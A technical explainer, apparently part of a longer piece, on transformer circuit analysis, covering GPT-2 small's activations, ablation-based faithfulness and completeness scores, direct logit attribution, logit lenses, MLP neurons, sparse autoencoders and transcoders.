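# Which internal activations transformer circuit analysis needs, and how access to them limits what can be found

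## How a transformer computes, and what a circuit is

Circuit analysis explains a particular behaviour of a neural network by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out how those parts pass information to one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer computes a very large number of intermediate values between the text it receives and the word it outputs, and researchers can analyse its circuits only to the extent that they can access those values.

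GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient for illustrating those values because it has the same basic parts as current systems but is much smaller. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists its dimensions as 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and vectors 768 numbers wide.

### One prompt, from text to prediction

TransformerLens, a software library that records and edits the internals of language models, has a tutorial called *Exploratory Analysis Demo* that uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The natural next word is "Mary", which GPT-2 small predicts correctly.

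The model does not work on letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with an integer. This prompt comes to 15 tokens: a marker that opens the text, then When, John, and, Mary, went, to, the, shops, a comma, John, gave, the, bag, to. (Rarer names can split into several tokens, which makes prompts hard to compare, so researchers tend to pick names like these.)

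Next, the model turns each integer into a vector, its embedding:

$$x_i^{0} = W_E[t_i] + W_P[i]$$

Here $i$ is the position, from 1 to 15, and $t_i$ is the integer for the token at that position. $W_E$ is a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and $W_P$ has one for each position. The result, $x_i^0$, is a list of 768 numbers.

That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer's output cancels it.

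Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Before either part uses the stream, a step called layer normalisation puts the vector on a standard scale:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 768 entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Theoretical treatments often leave this step out because all of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights except the division by $\sigma$, which depends on the input.

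Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Write $z_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)$ for the normalised stream. Each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers at every position, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q z_i, \qquad k_i = W_K z_i, \qquad v_i = W_V z_i$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices belonging to that head. (These formulas omit the small constant terms that GPT-2 also adds.) The queries and keys set the attention pattern:

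$$A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head at position $i$ places on position $j$. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, and the condition $j \le i$ means that a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and projects the mixture back to 768 numbers:

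$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. So if some head at the final "to" places a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", 60% of its mixture is the value vector from the "Mary" position. Where the head draws from and what it carries away are separate matters, and the pattern $A$ settles only where.

The 12 heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. Calling the updated stream $x'_i$, the MLP then processes each position on its own:

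$$a_i = \mathrm{GELU}\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{LN}(x'_i) + b_{\text{in}}\right), \qquad m_i = W_{\text{out}}\, a_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are weight matrices, $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are learned constants, and GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. The vector $a_i$ holds the MLP hidden activations, one for each of 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. The vector $m_i$ is the MLP output, back down to 768 numbers. One full layer therefore does this to the stream:

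$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_i^{\ell,h} + m_i^{\ell}$$

with $\ell$ counting layers and $h$ counting heads. After layer 12 the model converts the last position's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

$$u = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_{15}^{12})$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, for which GPT-2 reuses the table $W_E$. A final softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities.

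Researchers studying this prompt usually track the log-odds of the two names:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}}$$

where $p$ is a token's probability. TransformerLens measured 3.337 here, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as likely as "John". Across eight prompts of the same form the average was 3.552, with single prompts anywhere from 1.72 to 5.767. The attraction of this measure is that it ignores a lot of what else the model has to decide, such as whether a name should come next at all, and isolates the choice between the two names.

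### Activations, weights and gradients

Activations are the values the model computes for a particular prompt. In the walk-through, they are the stream vectors, queries, keys, values, attention patterns, neuron values and logits. If "bag" were changed to "ball", the model would compute a new set. The matrices and tables written with a $W$, along with the learned constants, are weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt.

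A gradient is a rate of change. For an activation $v$ and a chosen output measure $m$, such as the log-odds above, it is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

the amount by which $m$ would change per unit of change in $v$, for very small changes. Suppose that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to one neuron is 0.2. Raising that neuron by 0.1 should then raise the log-odds by about 0.02, though nothing guarantees that raising it by 10 would raise them by 2. A gradient also belongs to one input and one output measure. If the researcher asks about "Mary" against "the" instead of "Mary" against "John", every gradient has to be computed again, even though the activations have not moved.

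### What makes a set of components a circuit

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes "circuit" as a fuzzy and poorly defined term. A clearer working definition treats one run of the model as a graph whose nodes are units of computation and whose edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. A circuit is a small subgraph that the researcher claims produces a given behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow the nodes to be whole components, such as heads and MLP layers, or features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for one concept. A circuit can describe the model's computation on a single prompt or across a whole task.

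The best-known example is the circuit for the task above, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads active at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry that signal to the final "to", where it directs the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John", so that they copy the other name to the output. The edges matter as much as the nodes here, because the paper claims that the signal reaches the name movers' queries and so changes where they attend.

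To test such a claim, researchers remove things and see what breaks. Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value and lets the rest of the model run on. The simplest choice is zero. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, zeroing the values of a single first-layer head raised GPT-2 small's average prediction error on one sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. But zero is an arbitrary number to a model whose later layers may depend on a head's usual output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the activation's average over a reference set of inputs:

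$$v(x) \;\rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\,[v(d)]$$

Here $v(x)$ is the node's activation on input $x$, $D$ is the reference set, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The choice of $D$ determines what information the ablation removes. Their reference sentences kept the grammar of the originals but used three unrelated names, so averaging removed information about which name was repeated but preserved the fact that a name stood at that position.

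With that in hand, two scores are standard. The versions below are those of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}$$

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(\overline{C},x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}$$

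$M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the circuit. $m(M,x)$ is the output measure when nothing is ablated, and $m(\varnothing,x)$ is the measure when every node is ablated. $m(C,x)$ is the measure when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated, and $m(\overline{C},x)$ is the measure when only the circuit is mean-ablated. The averages are taken over the inputs $x$ in the test set. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness. Suppose the log-odds are 3.5 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.0 for the circuit alone and 0.7 with the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then about 0.86 and completeness is 0.2, so a fifth of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

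The second score is needed because models often have redundant mechanisms. If two identical mechanisms run in parallel and either is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score despite missing the other. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main name movers at once, the log-odds fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

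Their completeness test was stricter than the formula above. It required the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same set of heads was removed from both, for every possible set. Their circuit reproduced 87% of the model's average log-odds of 3.56, and it passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for sets that would break the match, they found some where the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, came even closer to the full model's log-odds but failed even on the random sets, which suggests that high faithfulness is easy to reach with an incomplete circuit.

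More recently, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reported the same problem. It describes circuits of 20 neurons whose faithfulness averaged 1.01 over 16 prompts. (A score can exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance.) But for some of those prompts, removing the circuit left much of the correct token's probability in place.

Both scores also depend on the ablation method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several alternatives to replacing an activation with zero or its mean, including using a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's predictions or the activation's value on a contrasting input. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that faithfulness can change substantially with the method. Mean ablation is intermediate in rigour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable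 circuits* (2025) found that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than activation patching, which swaps in a value from a run on another input. The circuits in that work still fell short of causal scrubbing, a harder test that swaps in activations from any input the explanation treats as equivalent.

These numbers also depend on what counts as a node. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour. The 87% therefore describes 26 heads working with 12 intact MLP layers, whose contribution the circuit does not explain.

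### The inventory for fifteen tokens

The John and Mary prompt gives a sense of scale. These are the numbers GPT-2 small computes or uses while processing it:

| Quantity | How the count arises | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 12 layers × 12 heads × 15 × 15 positions | 32,400 |
| Queries, keys and values | 3 × 12 layers × 12 heads × 15 positions × 64 | 414,720 |
| Head outputs, kept separate | 12 layers × 12 heads × 15 positions × 768 | 1,658,880 |
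| Residual stream entering each layer | 12 layers × 15 positions × 768 | 138,240 |
| MLP hidden activations | 12 layers × 15 positions × 3,072 | 552,960 |
| MLP outputs | 12 layers × 15 positions × 768 | 138,240 |
| Logits | 15 positions × 50,257 tokens | 753,855 |
| Weights | the same for every prompt | about 124 million |

Gradients add one more number per activation for each output measure the researcher picks. The attention patterns are small here, and nearly half their entries are zeros because tokens can't attend to later tokens. Their size grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the other activations grow in proportion to it. At GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, the patterns contain about 151 million numbers, more than any other row.

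Anyone who has the weights and the 15 token integers can recompute the whole table, but someone who sees only the model's reply can recompute none of it. Much outside research on commercial models is done with access somewhere between these two. What a researcher must see, change or recompute also depends on the claim. A single row of 15 attention weights is enough to show that a head at the final "to" attends to "Mary". Showing that the head affects the answer requires replacing its output and rerunning every later computation, and showing that nothing else does the same job requires repeating that for many combinations of heads.

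## The residual stream and the separate outputs added to it

GPT-2 small computes its prediction from a single vector, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. That vector is a sum of separate outputs, and a researcher who records them before the model adds them can work out how far each one pushed the answer towards "Mary". Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

### Splitting the log-odds

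Applying the layer equation from the previous section 12 times gives the final stream at the last position:

$$x_{15}^{12} = x_{15}^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12} o_{15}^{\ell,h} + m_{15}^{\ell}\right)$$

That is one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Now let $d$ be the row of $W_U$ for "Mary" minus the row for "John". The log-odds are then

$$u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} = d \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x_{15}^{12}-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + d \cdot \beta$$

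The only step here that isn't linear is the division by $\sigma$. The rest fits into one fixed direction $w$, which is $\gamma \odot d$ with its own mean subtracted. (Subtracting the mean from $w$ has the same effect as subtracting $\mu$ from the stream.) Substituting the sum gives

$$u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} = \frac{w \cdot x_{15}^{0}}{\sigma} + \sum_{\ell,h} \frac{w \cdot o_{15}^{\ell,h}}{\sigma} + \sum_{\ell} \frac{w \cdot m_{15}^{\ell}}{\sigma} + d\cdot\beta$$

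Each fraction is one component's direct contribution. The last term is constant for any given pair of names. In GPT-2 small it favours "John" by about 1, according to TransformerLens, and it cancels if the researcher averages over prompts in which the two names swap roles.

The same tutorial applies this to its eight prompts. Nearly all of the model's preference for the right name comes from attention layers, and most of it from a few heads. L9H6 and L9H9 add a lot to that preference (numbering starts at zero, so L9 is the tenth layer), while L10H7 and L11H10 strongly reduce it. L10H7 alone contributes about −1.9, which makes the wrong name seven times as likely. These four heads are among the name movers and opposing heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and they were found here without any interventions.

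How much credit a head gets depends on the output measure. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trains a one-layer model with two heads on a symbolic version of the task. The model has no MLPs and no normalisation, so the sum is exact. One head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names, and the other's along their difference. The first head raises both names about equally, so it adds almost nothing to the log-odds between them. An analysis of the log-odds alone would therefore give it almost no credit for ruling out every other name.

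### Reading the partial sums

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer:

$$\text{lens}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_{15}^{\ell})$$

The logit lens shows what the model would output if every later layer added nothing. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as reading the running total and direct logit attribution as reading the individual terms. In the TransformerLens analysis of the John and Mary prompts, the running total showed no sign of the right answer until layer 7. The signal for that answer rose sharply at the attention part of layer 9 and then fell.

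The formula above divides each partial sum by its own $\sigma$, whereas TransformerLens divides all of them by the $\sigma$ of the final stream. The differences between successive readings equal the contributions in the sum only when every reading uses that shared $\sigma$.

In five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Chlenski and colleagues found that the lens came close to the final output distribution only in the last one to three layers, so earlier readings often can't be treated as drafts of the final answer. Earlier layers may use a different format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the plain lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and fixed this by training a translation from each layer's format to the final one.

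A newer variant is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the trained translation with an average of gradients over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_{t}^{\ell}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The lens then unembeds $J_\ell x^\ell$ instead of $x^\ell$. The researchers say that it recovers meaningful words in layers where the plain lens does not, though roughly the first third of the model stays noisy. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the opposite on smaller models: the plain lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The plain lens already works fairly well on GPT-2, so there may have been less to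 correct. Either way, a lens that works on one model needs checking again on the next.

### Different components, same total

Consider a toy model with one layer, two heads and an MLP, and ignore the constant term. Suppose that the embedding contributes +0.2 to the log-odds, head A +2.1, head B −0.7 and the MLP +0.9. The total is 2.5. Here is that model alongside two others that give the same answer with the same confidence:

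| | Embedding | Head A | Head B | MLP | Stream after attention | Final log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.2 | +2.1 | −0.7 | +0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Model 2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +2.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Model 3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Someone who sees only the final log-odds can't tell these models apart. In Model 1 head A contributes most of the log-odds for the answer, in Model 2 the MLP contributes most, and in Model 3 head A lowers them.

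Real models have much more hidden cancellation than this. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split logits into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. One prediction therefore depends on thousands of components when contributions are counted by absolute size, but only dozens when they are measured against the net total. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, eight components were enough to produce the same token when every other neuron and attention channel at that position was set to zero. Eight random components were never enough. The computation at earlier positions was still running, so the eight components account for only the last step.

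Recording the stream between sublayers narrows things down. Subtracting the stream before a sublayer from the stream after it gives that sublayer's whole output vector:

$$\sum_{h} o_i^{\ell,h} = x'_i - x_i^{\ell-1}, \qquad m_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell} - x'_i$$

That subtraction exposes Model 2, but Models 1 and 3 still look identical because the outputs of both heads were added to the stream in one step. The subtraction also needs $x'$, the stream between attention and MLP. With readings only at the layer boundaries, it gives the sum of the attention and MLP outputs. The Pythia models have no such midpoint because their attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input, which is why Oskin left them out.

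To separate the heads, a researcher has to record something earlier. Elhage and colleagues point out that standard code stacks the heads' mixtures of values and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, which is mathematically the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding the results:

$$W_O^{\text{all}} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

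Here $r^h$ is head $h$'s mixture, a vector of 64 numbers. An ordinary run never produces the separate head outputs. To compute them, the researcher needs the stacked mixtures and the output weights, and must multiply them head by head.

With the attention pattern and values as well, each head's contribution splits again, by source position:

$$\frac{w \cdot o_{15}^{\ell,h}}{\sigma} = \sum_{j \le 15} \frac{A_{15,j}\,\left(w \cdot W_O^h v_j\right)}{\sigma}$$

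*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses a similar split, without the normalisation, to compare how much two stretches of a prompt contribute to the next token.

In some newer designs, adding up the separate outputs is not enough to reconstruct the residual stream. The hyper-connection models in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) keep several residual streams and mix them between layers, so the calculation also requires the mixing matrices for the given input.

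### The normalisation scale

Every contribution above contains $\sigma$, which depends on the whole final stream and so changes from prompt to prompt. It is one number per position, so it takes almost no storage. Without it, a researcher can rank the components within one prediction but can't measure each one's contribution in log-odds or compare contributions across prompts.

Having recorded $\sigma$, researchers usually treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that this leaves the computed result unchanged, and as bookkeeping for one run it is exact. The trouble starts when someone reads a contribution as a prediction of what would happen if the component were gone. Removing an output $c$ from the final stream also changes the scale, from $\sigma$ to some $\sigma'$, and the true direct effect is

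$$\underbrace{\frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma}}_{\text{attribution}} + \; w \cdot (x - c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)$$

The extra term rescales everything that remains. Suppose that removing head B in Model 1, which contributes −0.7, lowers the scale $\sigma$ from 10 to 8. The other components add up to 3.2, and the smaller scale raises that to 4.0. Removing head B therefore raises the log-odds from 2.5 to 4.0, a change more than twice the size of its attribution. Removing a component with an attribution of zero can also change the log-odds if its output is large enough to change $\sigma$.

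Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 small over 1,000 text sequences. On average, the attribution missed the direct effect by 49% of that effect's typical size. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model with a fixed number in place of $\sigma$, and its error was zero. They also found "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 medium, which work mainly through the scale. These neurons move all logits by about the same amount, so their direct effect on any log-odds is very small. Ablating them made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version with a fixed scale.

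The 49% may overstate the problem for log-odds, because Baroni and colleagues scored the logit of the correct token, and the error grows with the quantity being rescaled. In one TransformerLens example, the logit for "Mary" is 18.09, but its lead over "John" is only 2.74. Chlenski and colleagues used log-odds and found a smaller effect, with rescaling amounting to 6% to 16% of the direct change. But they deleted sentences from prompts in other models, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The error probably doesn't change the conclusion for a head near the top of the ranking, but it could easily flip the sign of the small contributions that many heads make.

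### Components that act through other components

Even if $\sigma$ is handled perfectly, direct logit attribution covers only the last step of the computation. The sum for the John and Mary prompt includes only outputs at position 15. The heads that detect the repeated name act at position 11, the second "John", so their direct contribution is exactly zero. They affect the logits through later heads, and tracing that effect requires changing activations and rerunning the model.

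A low score for direct contribution can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs contribute almost nothing directly to the choice between the names, but Wang and colleagues found that ablating only the first MLP reversed the sign of the log-odds.

A component with an indirect role can also produce a misleading score. Suppose an MLP's output matters because a later head reads and transforms it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues that unembedding the MLP's output directly then measures a "side-effect" and invites an illusory interpretation. The correct method is to pass the output through the later head's matrices before unembedding it. This still doesn't work for components whose role is to change where a later head attends.

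One response is to split a later head's queries and keys into contributions from earlier components, which is possible because they are also linear in the normalised stream. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, repeat this split from the output back to the embeddings. Using the weights and a single run per prompt, they recovered all three connections they tested between groups of heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

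When a head writes directly to the logits, direct logit attribution can be reliable. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a model that places digits in a grid of columns and boxes. Direct logit attribution suggested that certain heads each suppress digits already present in a particular part of the grid. Mean-ablating a head assigned to one box shifted the relevant logits by 0.937, compared with −0.108 for a control.

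### What stream vectors show on their own

Suppose a researcher has the stream at every layer but no separate head outputs, no weights and no means of intervening. The natural tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a recorded activation:

$$p(\text{property}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a \cdot x_i^{\ell} + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted on labelled examples and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. A probe might predict, from the stream at the final "to", which name appeared twice. If it succeeds on new prompts, that information is present at that layer and position in a form that a linear readout can extract. Running it at every layer shows where the information first becomes readable. The logit lens does a similar job with the model's own unembedding in place of fitted weights, though that does require $W_U$.

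Some findings from lens readings matter for safety. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which lens readings contained facts that a model had been explicitly told not to reveal. On character-counting tasks, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applied the lens before the attention and MLP parts of each layer to locate where the model suppresses the correct answer.

Probe and lens readings of the residual stream are not enough to identify a circuit. Models 1 and 3 in the table could have identical streams produced by different heads, and any probe would score the same on both. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks top at layer 10, and that information the model does rely on may never rank top. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*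 distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm, and says the Jacobian lens finds variables. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) is similarly cautious about its own lens readings, and intervenes on the same residual states to test whether the model uses what the lens shows.

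## MLP hidden activations, MLP outputs and learned features

An MLP's contribution to the log-odds is itself a sum of smaller contributions. Each neuron has its own column in the output matrix, and the MLP adds those columns together, each scaled by its neuron's activation. For GPT-2 small:

$$m_i = \sum_{n=1}^{3072} a_{i,n}\, w_n + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $a_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, and $w_n$ is column $n$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. A researcher can therefore read an MLP in two places: at the 3,072 hidden activations before the final projection, or at the 768 output numbers after it. Anyone with $W_{\text{out}}$ can compute the output from the activations. The reverse is impossible from the output alone, because 768 numbers don't determine 3,072 unknowns. (Someone who has the MLP's input and its weights can recompute the activations.)

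### Why single neurons are natural units and single output numbers are not

The individual entries of a vector are natural units only if the model treats them individually. The model does this in the MLP's hidden layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU, a simple nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero, gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the computation depends on those particular axes. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

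The MLP output has no privileged basis, so its individual entries are arbitrary units of analysis. Once the fixed parts of the normalisation are folded into the neighbouring weights, one can rotate every vector that the model writes to the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream to match. The model then makes exactly the same predictions, even though all 768 entries of $m_i$ have changed.

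According to Arora and colleagues, earlier circuit studies that compared neurons with learned features had used entries of the MLP output as their "neurons". Circuits built from those entries were poor, which supported the belief that neurons were the wrong unit for circuit analysis.

### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with hidden activations on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. The task was subject-verb agreement, where the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder templates put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete".

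For each of four templates, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 held-out pairs. The sentences in a pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They scored every unit by its estimated effect on the log-odds of the two verb forms, kept the highest-scoring units, and mean-ablated the rest. They first computed the scores with Integrated Gradients, which here averaged an activation's gradient over ten values between those it took on the two sentences.

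Circuits built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of similar quality built from MLP outputs. Features from sparse autoencoders, which the next part explains, still did somewhat better than neurons.

A different scoring method, RelP (short for relevance patching), closed that gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The score is

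$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial\, \text{log-odds}_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ is its partner. "Frozen" means that the gradient runs through a simplified copy of the model, in which the researcher has fixed the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and part of the MLP nonlinearity at their values for that sentence. One backward pass is enough.

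The simplified copy needs one correction. Llama's neurons are gated, which means that each one multiplies two readings of the MLP's input:

$$a_n = \mathrm{sigmoid}(g_n)\; g_n\, p_n$$

Here $g_n$ and $p_n$ are both linear in the input. If the sigmoid is frozen at 0.5, $g_n$ is 4 and $p_n$ is 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying the input by the gradient assigns 6 to the route through $g_n$ and 6 to the route through $p_n$, for a total of 12. Each gated MLP on a path would double the path's score, so a path through five of them would get 32 times the correct score. RelP's "half rule" halves the gradient at each such product, so the scores add up to the correct total. The sigmoid is frozen only when computing the scores, and Arora and colleagues tested the chosen neurons in the ordinary model.

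The same pattern held in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. It also held in Llama when neurons were chosen without the partner sentences. This is partly because a few hidden activations have very high scores, so a short list covers most of the effect. High-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, whereas high-scoring neurons were spread across the model's layers. For "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons at "secretaries" and "near" tended to track whether the subject was plural, and very late neurons at "cars" tended to track the form of the coming verb.

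The figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons, and every attention head kept running. In the John and Mary circuit, by contrast, 26 heads worked alongside 12 intact MLP layers. The circuit was also much less compact when measured in connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

A harder test is a question that takes two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used learned features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this kind of question, and found an intermediate step that represents Texas. Arora and colleagues looked for the same step in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

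Their method kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 neurons that appeared on every dataset. This left 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand, using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories from the Anthropic study, which used a different model and different units.

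They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named another state's capital. Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of the 50 questions of this type that they tested.

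This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step in computing the answer. It is weaker evidence about the whole circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, and the other 234 remain unexplained.

### Sparse autoencoders

Even the chosen neurons did not always match their labels well. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Many researchers therefore train a new set of units, called features, and build circuits from those.

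The simplest tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that receives an activation vector $x$ and tries to reproduce it using only a few active features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The vector $f$ holds the feature activations and has many more entries than $x$, often 32 times as many or more. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activations, so training pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually look at the passages of text that activate it most.

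Training an SAE requires the activations at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 10, over a large body of text. The SAE's features describe what the model represents there. They don't describe how an MLP computes one feature from another, because a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that this feature activates a later feature. A connection measured through the neurons holds only for that sentence, so the researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature could be active without activating it.

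### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder imitates the MLP itself. Its input is the MLP's input, $z$, and its target is the MLP's output, $m$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

Training therefore requires matched pairs of MLP inputs and outputs. Each feature ends up with an encoder vector $e$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the output. If feature $s$ is in an earlier layer than feature $t$, its direct contribution to $t$ at the same token (ignoring normalisation) is

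$$f_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

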